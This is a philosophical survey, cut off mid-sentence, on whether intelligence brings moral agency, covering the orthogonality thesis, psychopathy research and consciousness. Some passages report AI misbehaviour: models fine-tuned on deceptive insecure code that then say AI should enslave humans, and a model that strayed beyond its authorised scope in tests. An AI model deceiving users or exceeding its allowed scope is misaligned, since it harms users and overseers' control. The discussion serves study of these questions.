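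He also admits that his argument is slightly circular, because it assumes that a highly intelligent agent can have a stable final goal such as making paperclips, which is part of what he is trying to show. That assumption would be wrong if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any such agent that discovers them must act on them. Philosophers dispute each of these claims. Müller and Cannon would reply that people who warn about AI also have an assumption to defend, though they rarely state it. They assume that no goal is really better than any other, which would leave nothing for reflection to discover.

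People do revise their ends by reflecting on them, as Müller and Cannon say. A man who has spent ten years planning revenge may give it up when he notices what it is doing to his children, because he loves them as well as hating his enemy, and the two ends conflict. Reflection also changes vague ends, as when someone who wants a successful life decides that success isn't mainly about money. But a machine with one precise goal has no other end to weigh against it and nothing vague to interpret. So whether reflection improves an agent's ends depends on which other ends it has, and greater intelligence does not supply those.

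### The ideally coherent Caligula

The philosopher Sharon Street argues that someone could think hard and remove every conflict among his values without ending up with decent ones, contrary to what a defender of reason might hope. She uses an example from Allan Gibbard, a version of the Roman emperor Caligula whose aim is to make other people suffer as much as possible. This Caligula is *ideally coherent*, meaning that he knows all the facts, his values fit together perfectly, and no further reflection would change them. Unlike the man who planned revenge, who had his children to think of, Caligula has no other value that could give him pause.

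*Objectivity and Truth* (2010) sets out how three schools of thought respond to him:

- Kantians deny that he could exist. If Korsgaard is right that valuing anything commits a person to valuing humanity, there must be a flaw in his thinking somewhere.
- Humeans such as Street accept that he could exist, and add that he could have a reason to torture people.
- Realists also accept that he could exist, but say that it would be wrong for him to act on his values.

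The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought the Humean verdict, that Caligula makes no mistake in torturing people, was repugnant enough to count against Humean views, since we are surer that torture is wrong than we are of any theory about reasons. That is a good argument for realism, but it doesn't show that someone like Caligula is impossible. Realists think he is making a mistake, yet they agree with Humeans that he could think as clearly as anyone and still go on torturing people.

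Street also uses such characters against realism. People start out with all sorts of values, and she argues that if there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone values, only a few people will have started in the right place, much as only a few people win a lottery. She concludes that we should expect to be as hopelessly wrong as Caligula. *Moral Lottery* (2011) replies that we give lottery tickets equal odds because we know how the draw works, and that we have no similar reason to give every possible morality an equal chance of being true. This seems right, since we can be more confident that torture is wrong than that it is good. But Caligula can say the same for his own values, and reasoning further from them won't show him that he is wrong. Even if the realist is right about him, being right about morality takes decent starting values as well as good reasoning.

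A Kantian will object that Caligula is only a thought experiment, and that Street has described him without showing that he is possible. The objection is fair, but the Kantian then needs an argument that shows where the example fails. The most detailed arguments, Gewirth's and Korsgaard's, both struggle to get from an agent's concern for herself to a duty towards others. Until someone offers a better one, the orthogonality thesis survives for planning and prediction, where few people dispute it, and probably for general intelligence too.

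The thesis is mainly about conduct, but it also affects who is morally responsible. A machine that makes paperclips might know exactly how much people dislike being killed and use that knowledge only to predict when they will fight back. If Todd and Tognazzini are right, an agent that can't treat anyone's pain as a reason is not responsible for ignoring it, so this machine would not be a moral agent, even though it would be extremely intelligent and dangerous.

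### Do more capable AI models behave better?

Even if intelligence can serve any goal, the most intelligent agents might usually behave best. The economist Scott Sumner sees such a trend and is cautiously optimistic that it will continue with AI. *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?* divides his view into two claims. It gives at least a 90% chance that the most powerful beings of the future will cooperate with one another, but expresses much less confidence that they will cooperate with us. Humans are far more intelligent than chickens, and most of us know about the ethical objections to factory farms, yet our treatment of chickens seems to depend mainly on what it costs. The post suggests that people's treatment of animals improves, if anything, with wealth rather than intelligence.

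Researchers can study the question in language models, which differ widely in ability. In *Large-scale Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, Muhammad Shahrul Zaim bin Ahmad and Kazuhiro Takemoto (2025) tested more than 50 models on dilemmas about a self-driving car that cannot save everyone. The dilemmas came from the Moral Machine, a website where millions of people had already answered them. The researchers estimated how much each model's choices depended on factors such as the number and age of the people at risk, then compared this pattern with the human one. Among models with publicly available parameters, the larger ones were closer to human judgements. But new versions of a model were not consistently closer than old ones, and many models gave certain principles far more weight than people do.

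Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, compared 75 model configurations, from 0.27 billion parameters to about a trillion. The distance from human judgements, D, shrank as the size of the model, S, grew:

D ∝ S^(−0.10)

A model ten times larger was on average about 21% closer to human judgements, since 10^(−0.10) is about 0.79. The improvement was steady but slow, and size explained only about half of the variation among models.

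Matching the average person is a doubtful measure of morality. Visitors to the Moral Machine tended to spare athletic people over overweight ones and executives over the homeless, so a model could match them more closely by becoming more prejudiced. The studies also tested models' answers about imaginary crashes, which might differ from how the models act when they have something to gain.

A bigger problem is that training affects both capability and conduct. Taller children know more words, but only because children grow and learn words at the same time. Similarly, a larger model has usually learned from more human writing, including more moral argument, and the companies that can afford the largest models also spend the most on training them to give answers that people approve of. A correlation between capability and good behaviour could therefore come entirely from what developers chose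 to reward. If they had rewarded cruelty with the same effort, the most capable models might have been the cruellest. The correlation is also unreliable. Ahmad and Takemoto found that newer versions of a model were not consistently closer to human judgements. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI dropped the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Myers and Everett (2026) found in *Is An Intelligent Machine A Moral Machine?* that people nonetheless tend to infer good motives from a machine's intelligence.

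It would be more informative to change a model's training slightly, keeping its intelligence about the same, and observe its conduct. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) did something close to this in *Emergent Misalignment*. They further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a coding request with code that contains security flaws, without mentioning them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never gave such answers.

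Betley and colleagues also trained a model on secure code, and it stayed well behaved, so further training alone was not enough to cause the change. The insecure code alone was not enough either. When the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the model learned to write the same flawed code but did not become generally hostile. The change seems to depend on whether the examples showed an assistant deceiving the person it was supposed to help. In the same group's later experiments with GPT-4.1, a more capable model, the rate of bad answers rose to about 50%.

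Other researchers have found the same effect without training models on code. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. It appeared in models as small as half a billion parameters. A team at OpenAI largely reversed the effect with a few hundred examples of good behaviour.

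A few thousand examples are a tiny part of what such a model learns from, so they probably did not make GPT-4o much less intelligent. Roughly the same intelligence can therefore go with very different conduct, as the orthogonality thesis implies. But the results also complicate Bostrom's picture of a graph on which goals vary freely. These models learned one kind of deceit and also picked up other bad behaviour that nobody had trained them in, such as wanting to enslave people. This may be because people who do one of these things in human writing often do the others. A developer who changes one aim in a model like these may unintentionally change many others.

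## Knowing what is right without being moved by it

Gibbard's Caligula is imaginary, and it is unclear whether language models care about anything. Philosophers who want a real case of intelligence without morality usually turn to psychopathy, a personality disorder that involves callousness, dishonesty and a lack of guilt. Psychopaths might know what morality requires and not care. They would then have moral competence, the ability to recognise, apply and explain moral considerations, without moral motivation, the tendency to act on them.

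### How psychologists diagnose psychopathy

Most researchers diagnose psychopathy with the Revised Psychopathy Checklist, or PCL-R, which the Canadian psychologist Robert Hare published in 1991. A clinician interviews the person, reads their records and gives 0, 1 or 2 points on each of 20 items. The items, all listed in Nerantzi's *“All AIs are Psychopaths”?* (2025), include superficial charm, pathological lying, lack of remorse, impulsivity and juvenile delinquency. Wonderly's *Psychopathy, Agency, and Practical Reason* puts the threshold for a diagnosis at 30 out of 40 and the average person's score at about 4. Psychopaths make up less than 1% of the population, and the vast majority are men.

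Several items concern crime, so it is unsurprising that psychopaths commit a lot of it. But no item measures whether the person understands right and wrong, so researchers have to test that separately. Very different people can also receive the same diagnosis, because someone could score 0 on any five items and still reach 30 with full marks on the other fifteen. In principle, one psychopath could plan his life carefully while another is extremely impulsive.

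Most psychopaths are intelligent enough that a lack of intelligence can't explain how they behave, though they are not especially clever, despite how films often portray them. Wonderly writes that they typically perform at or above average on intelligence tests, but a 2019 meta-analysis by Olga Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues found a slight negative correlation, about −0.07, between intelligence and total psychopathy scores. Intelligence therefore accounts for about half a percent of the variation in psychopathy. Manipulative charm went with slightly higher intelligence and emotional coldness with slightly lower.

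### Telling moral rules from conventions

Small children know that some rules depend on authority and others don't. They will say that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but that pulling someone's hair is wrong whatever the teacher says. The psychologist Elliot Turiel based the moral/conventional task on this distinction. The task bears directly on moral agency if Semler is right that having moral concepts involves telling moral norms from conventional ones.

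In 1995, the British psychologist James Blair gave the task to ten psychopaths and ten other offenders in secure hospitals. The other offenders drew the distinction, but the psychopaths generally did not. They were also less likely to mention the victim's suffering when they explained why an act was wrong. Blair thought that children learn to treat harm as a special kind of wrong because other people's distress upsets them, and that psychopaths never have this reaction.

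However, the psychopaths erred in an unexpected direction, tending to deny that *any* transgression was acceptable, no matter who allowed it (Levy 2014, *Psychopaths and blame*). Nerantzi writes the opposite, that psychopaths treat all transgressions as conventional, which would fit the theory better but isn't how Blair's subjects answered. A man who hopes for release has an obvious motive to tell a psychologist that everything is wrong, so his answers may not reveal what he thinks.

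*Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl, 2012) removed this incentive. The researchers told 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy that half of the acts on a list would be wrong even if no rule forbade them, then asked which ones these were. Prisoners could therefore not do well by condemning everything. Those with higher total psychopathy scores did no worse than the others, though some of the checklist's subscales predicted performance, as did IQ.

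Blair's result did not replicate in a larger sample with a stricter format. Some philosophers reply that the new task was easier because the prisoners knew how many acts to pick. A prisoner could also pass by working out which acts other people condemn most strongly, just as an anthropologist can learn a society's taboos without accepting them. The study is good evidence that psychopaths know how other people draw the distinction, which IQ plausibly helps with, but weaker evidence that they see a victim's pain as a reason to stop.

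### Judging moral dilemmas

Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (2010), compared 14 psychopaths and 23 other offenders from a Dutch forensic hospital with 35 healthy men. Each man answered 21 dilemmas in which harming one person would save several. In seven, the harm was impersonal, such as flipping a switch to send a runaway trolley towards one person instead of five. In the other 14 it was personal, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. All three groups accepted impersonal harms more often than personal ones, and the groups did not differ significantly. But the psychopaths seemed emotionally flatter, since a stressful task significantly raised levels of the hormone cortisol only in the other two groups.

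This is weaker support for the paper's title than it seems. With groups of 14 and 35, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the groups are about

2.8 × √(1/14 + 1/35) ≈ 0.89

standard deviations apart. For men's height, that would be a gap of roughly 6 centimetres, so Cima and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate difference in moral judgement. They also counted anyone who scored 26 or more on the checklist as a psychopath, where the usual threshold is 30. They had IQ scores for only seven of the psychopaths, whose average was 82, so these men were hardly the masterminds of popular imagination. And nobody measured how much the men cared about their answers. Cima and colleagues inferred that from their crimes and their flat emotions.

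The wording of the question may matter too. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues, 2013), psychopathic traits among French students affected what they said they would do but not what they judged acceptable. This seems to separate motivation from competence, but the Dutch study also asked about choice ("Would you...?"), and the psychopaths in it answered much as everyone else did.

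Small studies have given conflicting results. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 27 samples, totalling 4,376 people, and found a correlation of 0.14 between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement. If half of all people were high in psychopathy and half gave unusual answers, a correlation of 0.14 would mean that about 57% of the high scorers gave unusual answers, compared with 43% of everyone else. The true correlation may be lower, because the average was 0.18 in published studies and only 0.03 in the seven unpublished samples, though that difference fell just short of statistical significance. On tests where people judge which reasons matter most in a dilemma, the correlation was 0.10, which was not significantly different from zero.

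The meta-analysis did not cover the moral/conventional task, and most of its samples were students or members of the public who filled in questionnaires, not diagnosed offenders. It also counted a willingness to sacrifice one person for several as a sign of a moral deficit. That standard does not distinguish someone who sincerely thinks we should save as many lives as possible from someone who simply doesn't mind killing.

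A statistical method called the CNI model tries to tell these two apart. It uses dilemmas that vary in whether the act does more good than harm and in whether a moral norm forbids it or requires it. From a group's answers, it estimates sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to norms (N) and a general preference for doing nothing (I). In a case like the footbridge, where the act saves more lives but a norm forbids it, the probability of acting is:

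P(act) = C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

If C is 0.2 and both N and I are 0.5, the probability of sacrificing the man is 0.40. If C and N are both 0.1 and I stays at 0.5, that probability rises to about 0.51. The second group cares less about saving lives than the first, but sacrifices the man more often because it cares much less about the rule against killing.

According to the 2024 review *Beyond Trolleyology*, the link between psychopathy and weaker sensitivity to moral norms is very robust. Some studies also found weaker sensitivity to consequences, but others did not. These differences are in how people answer when asked for their own view, and don't show that anyone is unaware of the norms.

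Psychopaths may also have more trouble judging some harms than others. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (Cardinale and Marsh, 2015) reports three studies in which psychopathy impaired judgements about frightening people but barely affected judgements about physically hurting them. Wonderly quotes a rapist from Hare's work who admitted that he didn't understand his victims' fear, because he had been scared himself and it wasn't unpleasant. A test limited to physical harm might not have revealed this gap in his understanding.

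Part of the inconsistency may come from the diagnosis itself. *Rational, emotional, or both?* found that the four facets of the PCL-R had contrasting associations with people's moral decisions, so a total score can hide effects that cancel out. The systematic review *Are Psychopathy Checklist (PCL) Psychopaths Dangerous, Untreatable, and Without Conscience?* (Larsen, Jalava and Griffiths, 2020) found no consistent, well-replicated evidence of deficits in moral judgement. It did not include studies that used the CNI model, whose findings on norms are the best evidence for such deficits. Researchers have repeatedly found that people with psychopathic traits give less weight to moral norms, but they have not reliably found that psychopaths can't tell right from wrong.

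### Can psychopaths answer for what they do?

In the second version of Todd and Tognazzini's case, Tony can't see anyone's pain as a reason not to slap them. He might still know that other people disapprove of slapping. Most of the experiments test this kind of knowledge, so they don't settle whether psychopaths are like Tony. Philosophers disagree about whether psychopaths would be responsible if they were like him.

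Gary Watson thinks psychopaths are not accountable. He sees resentment as an early form of communication. Through it we demand that the other person show us some regard, and the demand makes sense only if he can understand it. If a psychopath's neighbour tells him to stop stealing her post, he can see that she might call the police, but Watson thinks he can't see her objection as a reason in itself. Watson describes psychopaths as "unreachable by the language of moral address". Shoemaker adds that to be accountable, a wrongdoer must be able to put himself in the victim's place and feel what he has put her through, which requires him to care about her.

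T. M. Scanlon and Matthew Talbert disagree. They point out that a psychopath, unlike a lion, can understand that taking your car will hurt you and still judge that this is no reason not to take it. Talbert thinks this judgement is insulting, and that you can reasonably resent it even if the thief cannot judge otherwise.

This is persuasive only if the thief is dismissing a reason, not missing one. A colour-blind electrician who thinks two wires look the same doesn't show contempt for the difference. If he knows he is colour-blind and connects the wires without asking anyone, though, we do blame him. A psychopath likewise knows that his victims object, even if he can't see why their objections should matter to him. But the electrician has his own reason to ask, because he doesn't want the house to burn down. The psychopath may have no such reason unless he fears punishment, so the comparison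 doesn't settle the dispute.

Watson and Shoemaker, Wonderly's two main examples of this view, both allow that a psychopath's actions can reflect his character, so we can call him cruel and mean it as a criticism. But they deny that he is accountable in the sense that would make him a fitting target for resentment. American courts go further and normally hold psychopaths criminally responsible. The experiments don't show that the courts are wrong to do this for psychopaths in general. A correlation of 0.14 leaves a lot of overlap between psychopaths and everyone else, and someone who gives moral norms less weight than most people do may still give them some.

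### Is psychopathy a failure of reason?

Hare describes a psychopath who was on his way to a party when he decided to buy some beer, then realised he had left his wallet at home. Instead of walking back for it, he picked up a heavy piece of wood and robbed the nearest petrol station, seriously injuring the attendant. Besides the harm it did to the attendant, the robbery was a foolish way for him to get what he wanted.

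Jeanette Kennett uses such cases to argue that psychopaths are at best rational in the short term. They adopt grand goals, such as becoming a doctor, and drop them the same day without having done anything to achieve them. Heidi Maibom adds that they overrate their own abilities and are slow to change course when something goes badly. If these faults explain their immorality, psychopaths are not examples of sound reasoning without morality, and they don't count against moral rationalism.

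Psychopaths make bad decisions, but there are several reasons to doubt that bad planning explains their lack of concern for others. Plenty of people are impulsive and abandon their plans, yet feel awful when they hurt someone. Wonderly herself asks why psychopaths' moral deficits seem so much worse than their general rational ones. Marko Jurjako and Luca Malatesti reviewed experiments on how psychopaths learn from rewards and punishments. They think psychopaths may overlook information about how to get what they want, but that they pursue their ends sensibly enough when they notice it.

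The way researchers find psychopaths also exaggerates the problem. The checklist gives points for impulsivity, irresponsibility and a lack of realistic long-term goals, and many studies recruit from prisons, where careful psychopaths are less likely to be. Nerantzi therefore compares AI to "subclinical" psychopaths, who are callous and manipulative but plan well. She notes that even this comparison is limited, because psychopaths are conscious people with an emotional abnormality, while there is not enough evidence that AI systems can feel anything.

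Kennett has a better argument that does not depend on reckless robberies. She thinks rational agents must be able to ask whether their desires give them reasons to act, and to be guided by the answer. Someone who could only work out how to satisfy their desires, however well, would not be rational in this sense. Kennett may be right about practical reason, but intelligence tests don't measure this ability. Psychopaths lack part of what rationality requires if she is right, or are rational but lack something else, such as sympathy, if her critics are right. Either way, being good at solving problems has not made psychopaths care about other people.

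### Autism and conscientiousness

In a 2002 paper, Kennett argued that reduced empathy alone doesn't explain why psychopaths are amoral, because autistic people can have reduced empathy without being amoral. Many autistic people find it hard to work out what others are thinking or feeling, yet they are often very conscientious. They may follow moral rules more strictly than most people do, and feel distressed when they learn that they have hurt someone.

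Kennett's explanation is Kantian. An autistic person who can't easily sense that a friend is upset can still reason that if his own interests matter, his friend's must too, and take this seriously. Kennett thinks the core moral motive is a concern to act in accordance with reason, and says of the psychopath that "indifference to reason is the key to his behavior". On this view, a moral agent needs to care about reasons as well as be able to follow an argument.

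The contrast is a strong objection to simple theories of empathy, but it supports Kennett's theory less well. Nerantzi explains that empathy includes representing someone else's state of mind (the cognitive part), sharing the feeling (the affective part), and some motivation to respond. Autistic people mostly have difficulty with the cognitive part. Once they realise that a friend is unhappy, many care as much as anyone else. Psychopaths tend to have the opposite problem, since a good manipulator has to know what his victim is feeling. So the conscientious autistic person may be acting out of ordinary concern for his friend, and may have used reason only to work out that she needed help.

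Victoria McGeer, replying to Kennett, suggested that some autistic people's moral commitment comes from a passionate desire for order, which is also a feeling, though it isn't sympathy. Someone who hates rule-breaking could behave very well without much insight into anyone's mind. Kennett could answer that Kant himself thought people need certain moral feelings before reason can influence them. But her view and McGeer's would then be hard to tell apart, because both say that a moral agent must care about something, and intelligence does not guarantee this.

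### What people infer from intelligence

People tend to infer good motives from intelligence, both in humans and in machines. Myers and Everett ran nine pre-registered studies of this tendency in the United Kingdom. Their abstract reports 3,895 participants, but the samples listed for the nine studies add up to 3,913. In the main studies, participants read about either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI and then rated his or its likely traits.

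In Study 2a, the researchers told 353 participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever those are, and described the agent as either high or low in it. Participants then answered three questions about moral competence, such as how well the agent could explain why an action was wrong, and three about moral motivation, such as how motivated it was to help others.

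They gave the more intelligent agent higher ratings on both. Myers and Everett report the size of each effect as a partial eta squared, which is the share of the variation in ratings that a factor explains once the analysis has set aside the other factors. For a comparison between two levels, it follows from the test statistic F and the error degrees of freedom, which were 349 here:

- Competence: 343.30 / (343.30 + 349) ≈ 0.50
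- Motivation: 68.21 / (68.21 + 349) ≈ 0.16

The effect on competence is reasonable, since a better reasoner can probably predict and explain more. The effect on motivation is smaller but harder to justify, because participants had read a definition under which the agent's goals could be anything.

In Study 3, Myers and Everett asked 365 people directly what would change if a breakthrough took Tom or OmegaAI from very low intelligence to superintelligence. Participants rated each change from −50 (drastically reduced) to 50 (drastically increased). They expected moral competence to rise by an average of 1.25 standard deviations for both agents, and moral motivation by 0.92 for the AI and 0.89 for Tom. They also expected both agents to become more trustworthy and more dangerous. When the researchers analysed competence and motivation together, people who expected a larger rise in motivation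 trusted the agent more, while those who expected a larger rise in competence trusted it slightly less. The second result would make sense if participants imagined an agent that understands morality well and might use that understanding against them.

These studies measure what people believe about intelligence and morality, not whether those beliefs are true. Myers and Everett note that the orthogonality thesis could be true or false regardless of what the public thinks.

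Their measure of motivation also has a weakness. One of its three questions asks how fair the agent is, and mentions being "unbiased and impartial". A participant could give a clever AI a high score for this because she expects it to make accurate decisions, without supposing that it cares about anyone. Participants may also have thought that a very unintelligent AI couldn't have motives at all, in which case they would rate a smarter one higher just for being able to have the aim of helping people. That might explain why, in Study 2b, increasing the agent's intelligence raised its perceived moral motivation by 1.07 standard deviations for OmegaAI but only 0.56 for Tom, since even an unintelligent man can obviously want to help.

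## Whether a moral agent must have experience

"Experience" can mean consciousness or knowledge gained through practice. A baby with colic has the first, because there is something it is like for her to be in pain. A nurse who has spent thirty years on hospital wards also has the second, because practice has taught her what frightened patients need. A very intelligent being might lack both. If moral agency requires either kind of experience, intelligence is sufficient only if it guarantees that kind.

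### Moral zombies

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves like one but has no experiences. It cries at sad films without feeling sad. Such a creature would also give to charity, betray its friends and apologise afterwards. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) thinks it would still not be a moral agent, because it lacks *sentience*, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain.

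Suppose a woman asks a zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves. Véliz doubts that it is responding to the reason the woman gave, since it has never felt pain and so doesn't understand what is happening to her. Véliz doesn't think a moral agent must have felt every kind of pain. Someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour, but only because he has some idea of what pain is like.

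Véliz also agrees with Hume that beliefs alone don't move anyone to act. When people consider hurting someone, they imagine the pain and flinch. A machine that felt nothing could have "values" only in the sense of a list of weighted items. Véliz concludes that "entities that do not feel cannot value", and that a being that values nothing can't act for moral reasons.

Véliz responds to the objection that a chess program fails to take up philanthropy only because it isn't clever enough. She replies that a program that disapproved of chess could at least switch itself off in protest. She also cites Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which implies that a highly intelligent machine could have no concern for anyone. This is a good answer to people who expect intelligence to produce concern, but the thesis also implies that a machine that feels nothing could have the relief of suffering as its final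 goal. Véliz has to say that such a goal would not really be the machine's own.

Himma reaches a similar conclusion from accountability. He finds it reasonable to suppose that free choice and knowledge of right and wrong, the two capacities in his standard account, both presuppose consciousness. He also thinks it irrational to praise or punish a being that can't feel pride or shame, however well it computes. Véliz adds that locking a robot in a cell would only look like punishment, because losing freedom is a punishment only for a being that values freedom.

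That is convincing about punishment, but people also ask a wrongdoer to explain himself, repair the damage and stop. A careless driver owes his victim these things even if he feels no shame. He is still capable of shame, so his case doesn't refute Himma, but that capacity doesn't seem to be what makes the demands reasonable.

### Semler's four capacities

Semler asks whether a being without phenomenal consciousness could have each of four capacities that moral agency seems to require. She accepts that a moral agent needs *access consciousness*, meaning that information is available to it for reasoning, memory and other mental processes. A zombie has access consciousness but not phenomenal consciousness, so it would pull its hand off a hot stove and could explain why, but would feel no pain.

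Semler begins with action, which on the standard theory involves beliefs, desires and intentions. In one of her examples, Kaitlyn packs her passport for Zurich because she believes that Switzerland is a country, but holding this belief doesn't feel like anything to her. Similarly, Thea can want a marker for a whiteboard without feeling any longing for it. One could object that Kaitlyn and Thea are conscious people who could bring these states to mind. The philosopher John Searle held that an unconscious state counts as mental only if it could in principle become conscious. If he was right, Semler's examples don't show that a being with no consciousness could have beliefs. But Searle's principle is controversial, and most theories explain belief by what it represents or causes, not by how it feels.

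The second capacity is having moral concepts and related ones, such as pain. Raffaele Rodogno compares a being without moral emotions to a blind woman who has a device that identifies the colour of whatever she touches. She could draw most of the inferences sighted people draw about red, but she would miss some, such as those about how colours affect people's moods. Semler thinks it is far too strict to say she has no concept of red. She could also learn that blue calms people, and even why. Similarly, a being that had never felt pain could know how it affects people, that they want to avoid it and that causing it is bad. We use this third-person concept when we think about somebody else's pain.

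The third capacity is responsiveness to moral reasons, which Fischer and Ravizza's account of responsibility also requires. In Semler's example, Aleks can take a short path home and injure a bystander, or take a longer one and injure nobody. To respond to the moral reason, he must notice that someone would get hurt, count this against the short path, and be able to take the longer one. Véliz says that he must also *feel* the pull of the reason. Semler replies that people often do the right thing without such a feeling, or despite feelings like anger or fear that pull them the other way.

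The fourth capacity, moral understanding, requires more than responding to reasons. Someone could follow a moral rulebook, giving each consideration its listed weight, without seeing why any of it matters. Semler uses the philosopher Alison Hills's account of understanding. To understand why an act is wrong, a person must be able to follow someone else's explanation, give one in her own words, and conclude from the reasons that the act is wrong. She must also be able to do this for similar cases. None of these abilities obviously requires feeling.

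Semler adds that people can often understand things well beyond what they have felt themselves. Mel has been sad, but that doesn't mean she knows what depression is like, and a depressed friend might resent the suggestion that she does. Nobody knows what it is like for an octopus to suffer, yet we can understand why it is wrong to make one suffer.

### Can a being that feels nothing care?

Véliz can accept most of this. Véliz claims that a moral agent must have felt at least something unpleasant, and Mel has, even though she has never been depressed. Semler calls this a "kernel" of experience and admits that her examples don't show it is unnecessary, because the people in them are all conscious. But she argues that anyone who thinks the kernel is necessary has to explain why. If Mel's own sadness contributes little to her understanding of depression, it is unclear why having felt some minor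 pain should make the difference between understanding harm and not understanding it at all.

In 2006, Nicolas Danziger and colleagues reported a study of twelve people born unable to feel physical pain. The participants recognised pain in other people's faces about as well as a comparison group did, but they tended to underestimate how painful an injury was when they couldn't see or hear the victim's reaction. So a person can learn a great deal about physical pain without feeling it, though some information is harder to get. These people do feel fear and grief, however, so they can still suffer. No experiment on humans could remove that capacity without removing the person's whole emotional life.

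In *Reality+* (2022), David Chalmers imagines "Vulcans", who are conscious but never feel pleasure, pain or any emotion. Suppose a Vulcan surgeon aims at her patients' welfare. She insists on waiting for the anaesthetist, even though she will miss a lecture she had planned to attend, because she knows that the patient would otherwise be in agony. She seems to be acting for a moral reason, and if she had skipped the anaesthetic to get to the lecture, the patient could fairly blame her. Véliz would have to deny both judgements, which is a serious problem for her view.

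The surgeon can't feel pride or shame either, so if the patient can fairly blame her, Himma is wrong to think that blame makes sense only for beings with such feelings. But she is still conscious, so her case doesn't refute his broader claim that moral agency presupposes consciousness. The case is harder to judge if we imagine that she has no experiences at all. This could be because consciousness matters, or because it is hard to imagine a surgeon without picturing someone who sees the operating table. Every moral agent we know of is conscious, but that doesn't settle the question, because they are all made of living cells too, and few people think that this is what makes them moral agents.

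Semler and Véliz disagree mainly about whether caring is a feeling. Semler describes an agent that believes helping a stranger is right and desires to do what is right. An unconscious agent can have that desire if a desire is whatever combines with beliefs to produce action, but it can't care about the stranger if caring means being able to feel something on her behalf. Semler says that an unconscious agent could even want good things for others more than for itself, since it would get no pleasure from satisfying its own wants. Véliz would call this concern for others a goal that someone programmed.

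Semler has the better case about understanding, because she can list what an unfeeling agent would know, while Véliz struggles to say what that knowledge leaves out. Neither has an argument about caring that the other must accept. Intelligence alone is not enough on either view, because Véliz requires feeling and Semler requires a desire to do what is right, which a brilliant planner could lack.

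### Why the young are better at geometry

In Book 6 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that young people can become good at geometry and mathematics but do not seem to become prudent. He explains that prudence concerns particular situations as well as general truths, and that people learn about particulars through experience, which takes time. Mathematics is about abstractions, so a clever boy can master it early. In subjects whose principles come from experience, he says, the young repeat the words without conviction.

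Aristotle gives an example from diet in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Someone who knows that light meat is easy to digest, but not which meats are light, is less useful to a sick person than someone who knows only that chicken is good for them. Similarly, a newly qualified doctor may know that she should be honest and kind, but not yet be able to tell whether a patient who asks "Will I be all right?" wants a survival rate or a few minutes' company. Intelligence will help her learn this faster, but she will still need to meet patients.

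Prudence is a much higher standard than moral agency, though. A seventeen-year-old boy who steals money from a friend is to blame even if he will be wiser at forty. He needed only enough experience to know that the money was his friend's and that his friend would miss it. Aristotle's remark shows that intelligence doesn't make anyone good at hard moral decisions, but it doesn't settle whether an intelligent person could fail to learn even the basics.

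### Brain damage in infancy

Steven Anderson, Antoine Bechara and colleagues described two such people in *Nature Neuroscience* in 1999. One was a woman of 20 who had been run over by a vehicle at 15 months. The other was a man of 23 who had had a brain tumour removed at three months. Both had damage to the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain, which is involved in planning and in learning from the outcomes of decisions. They had grown up in stable homes with educated parents, and their intelligence test results were normal. But both stole and lied repeatedly, neither showed guilt, and punishment did little to change their behaviour.

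People who suffer similar damage as adults can also begin to behave badly, but they can usually still reason about moral questions. These two patients could not do so at an adult level. Anderson and colleagues gave them dilemmas devised by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife. Kohlberg scored the reasons people give, not whether they say yes or no. The patients reasoned mostly about how to avoid punishment, as children of about ten typically do.

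The natural explanation is that the adult patients had learned about morality before their injuries and kept what they had learned, while the other two never learned it properly. Their homes gave them plenty of opportunity, so being around decent people was not enough. In a gambling task, they also lacked the normal bodily responses to a possible loss, such as slight sweating. A child who feels no dread at the thought of being in trouble or having hurt someone may learn much less from either. In humans, then, learning from practice may depend partly on feeling. Semler allows for this, but thinks another kind of being might acquire moral concepts from examples or definitions.

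Two people are too few to support a general conclusion. Doctors are more likely to notice a child with an old brain injury if she gets into trouble, so children who recovered well may be missing from the record. The injuries also differed. The woman had damage on both sides of the brain, and the man only on the right. Kohlberg's method measures how people justify their answers, which depends on how they talk as well as what they understand.

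Later work supports the contrast between early and late injuries. In 2014, Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues compared patients who had damaged the lower middle part of the prefrontal cortex in childhood with others who had damaged it as adults. Those with early damage were more willing to endorse breaking a moral rule or hurting someone for their own benefit, while those with adult damage rejected such selfish acts about as often as healthy people did. The groups were small because such injuries are rare, but the results suggest that a person can have normal intelligence and still not develop normal moral judgement, which is a different problem from understanding morality and not caring about it.

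### Is sampling choosing?

There is no good evidence that language models feel anything, and they have learned about grief and betrayal mostly from what people have written. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that they can't be morally responsible. He thinks a responsible agent must be able to commit itself to what it does, which requires having thoughts that mean something *to it* and being able to regard its actions as its own. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer is broken but not mistaken. Keshet thinks the outputs of language models are also about things only because people interpret them that way.

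His title refers to how the models produce text. A model gives each possible next token, a word or part of a word, a score z. It then turns the scores into probabilities:

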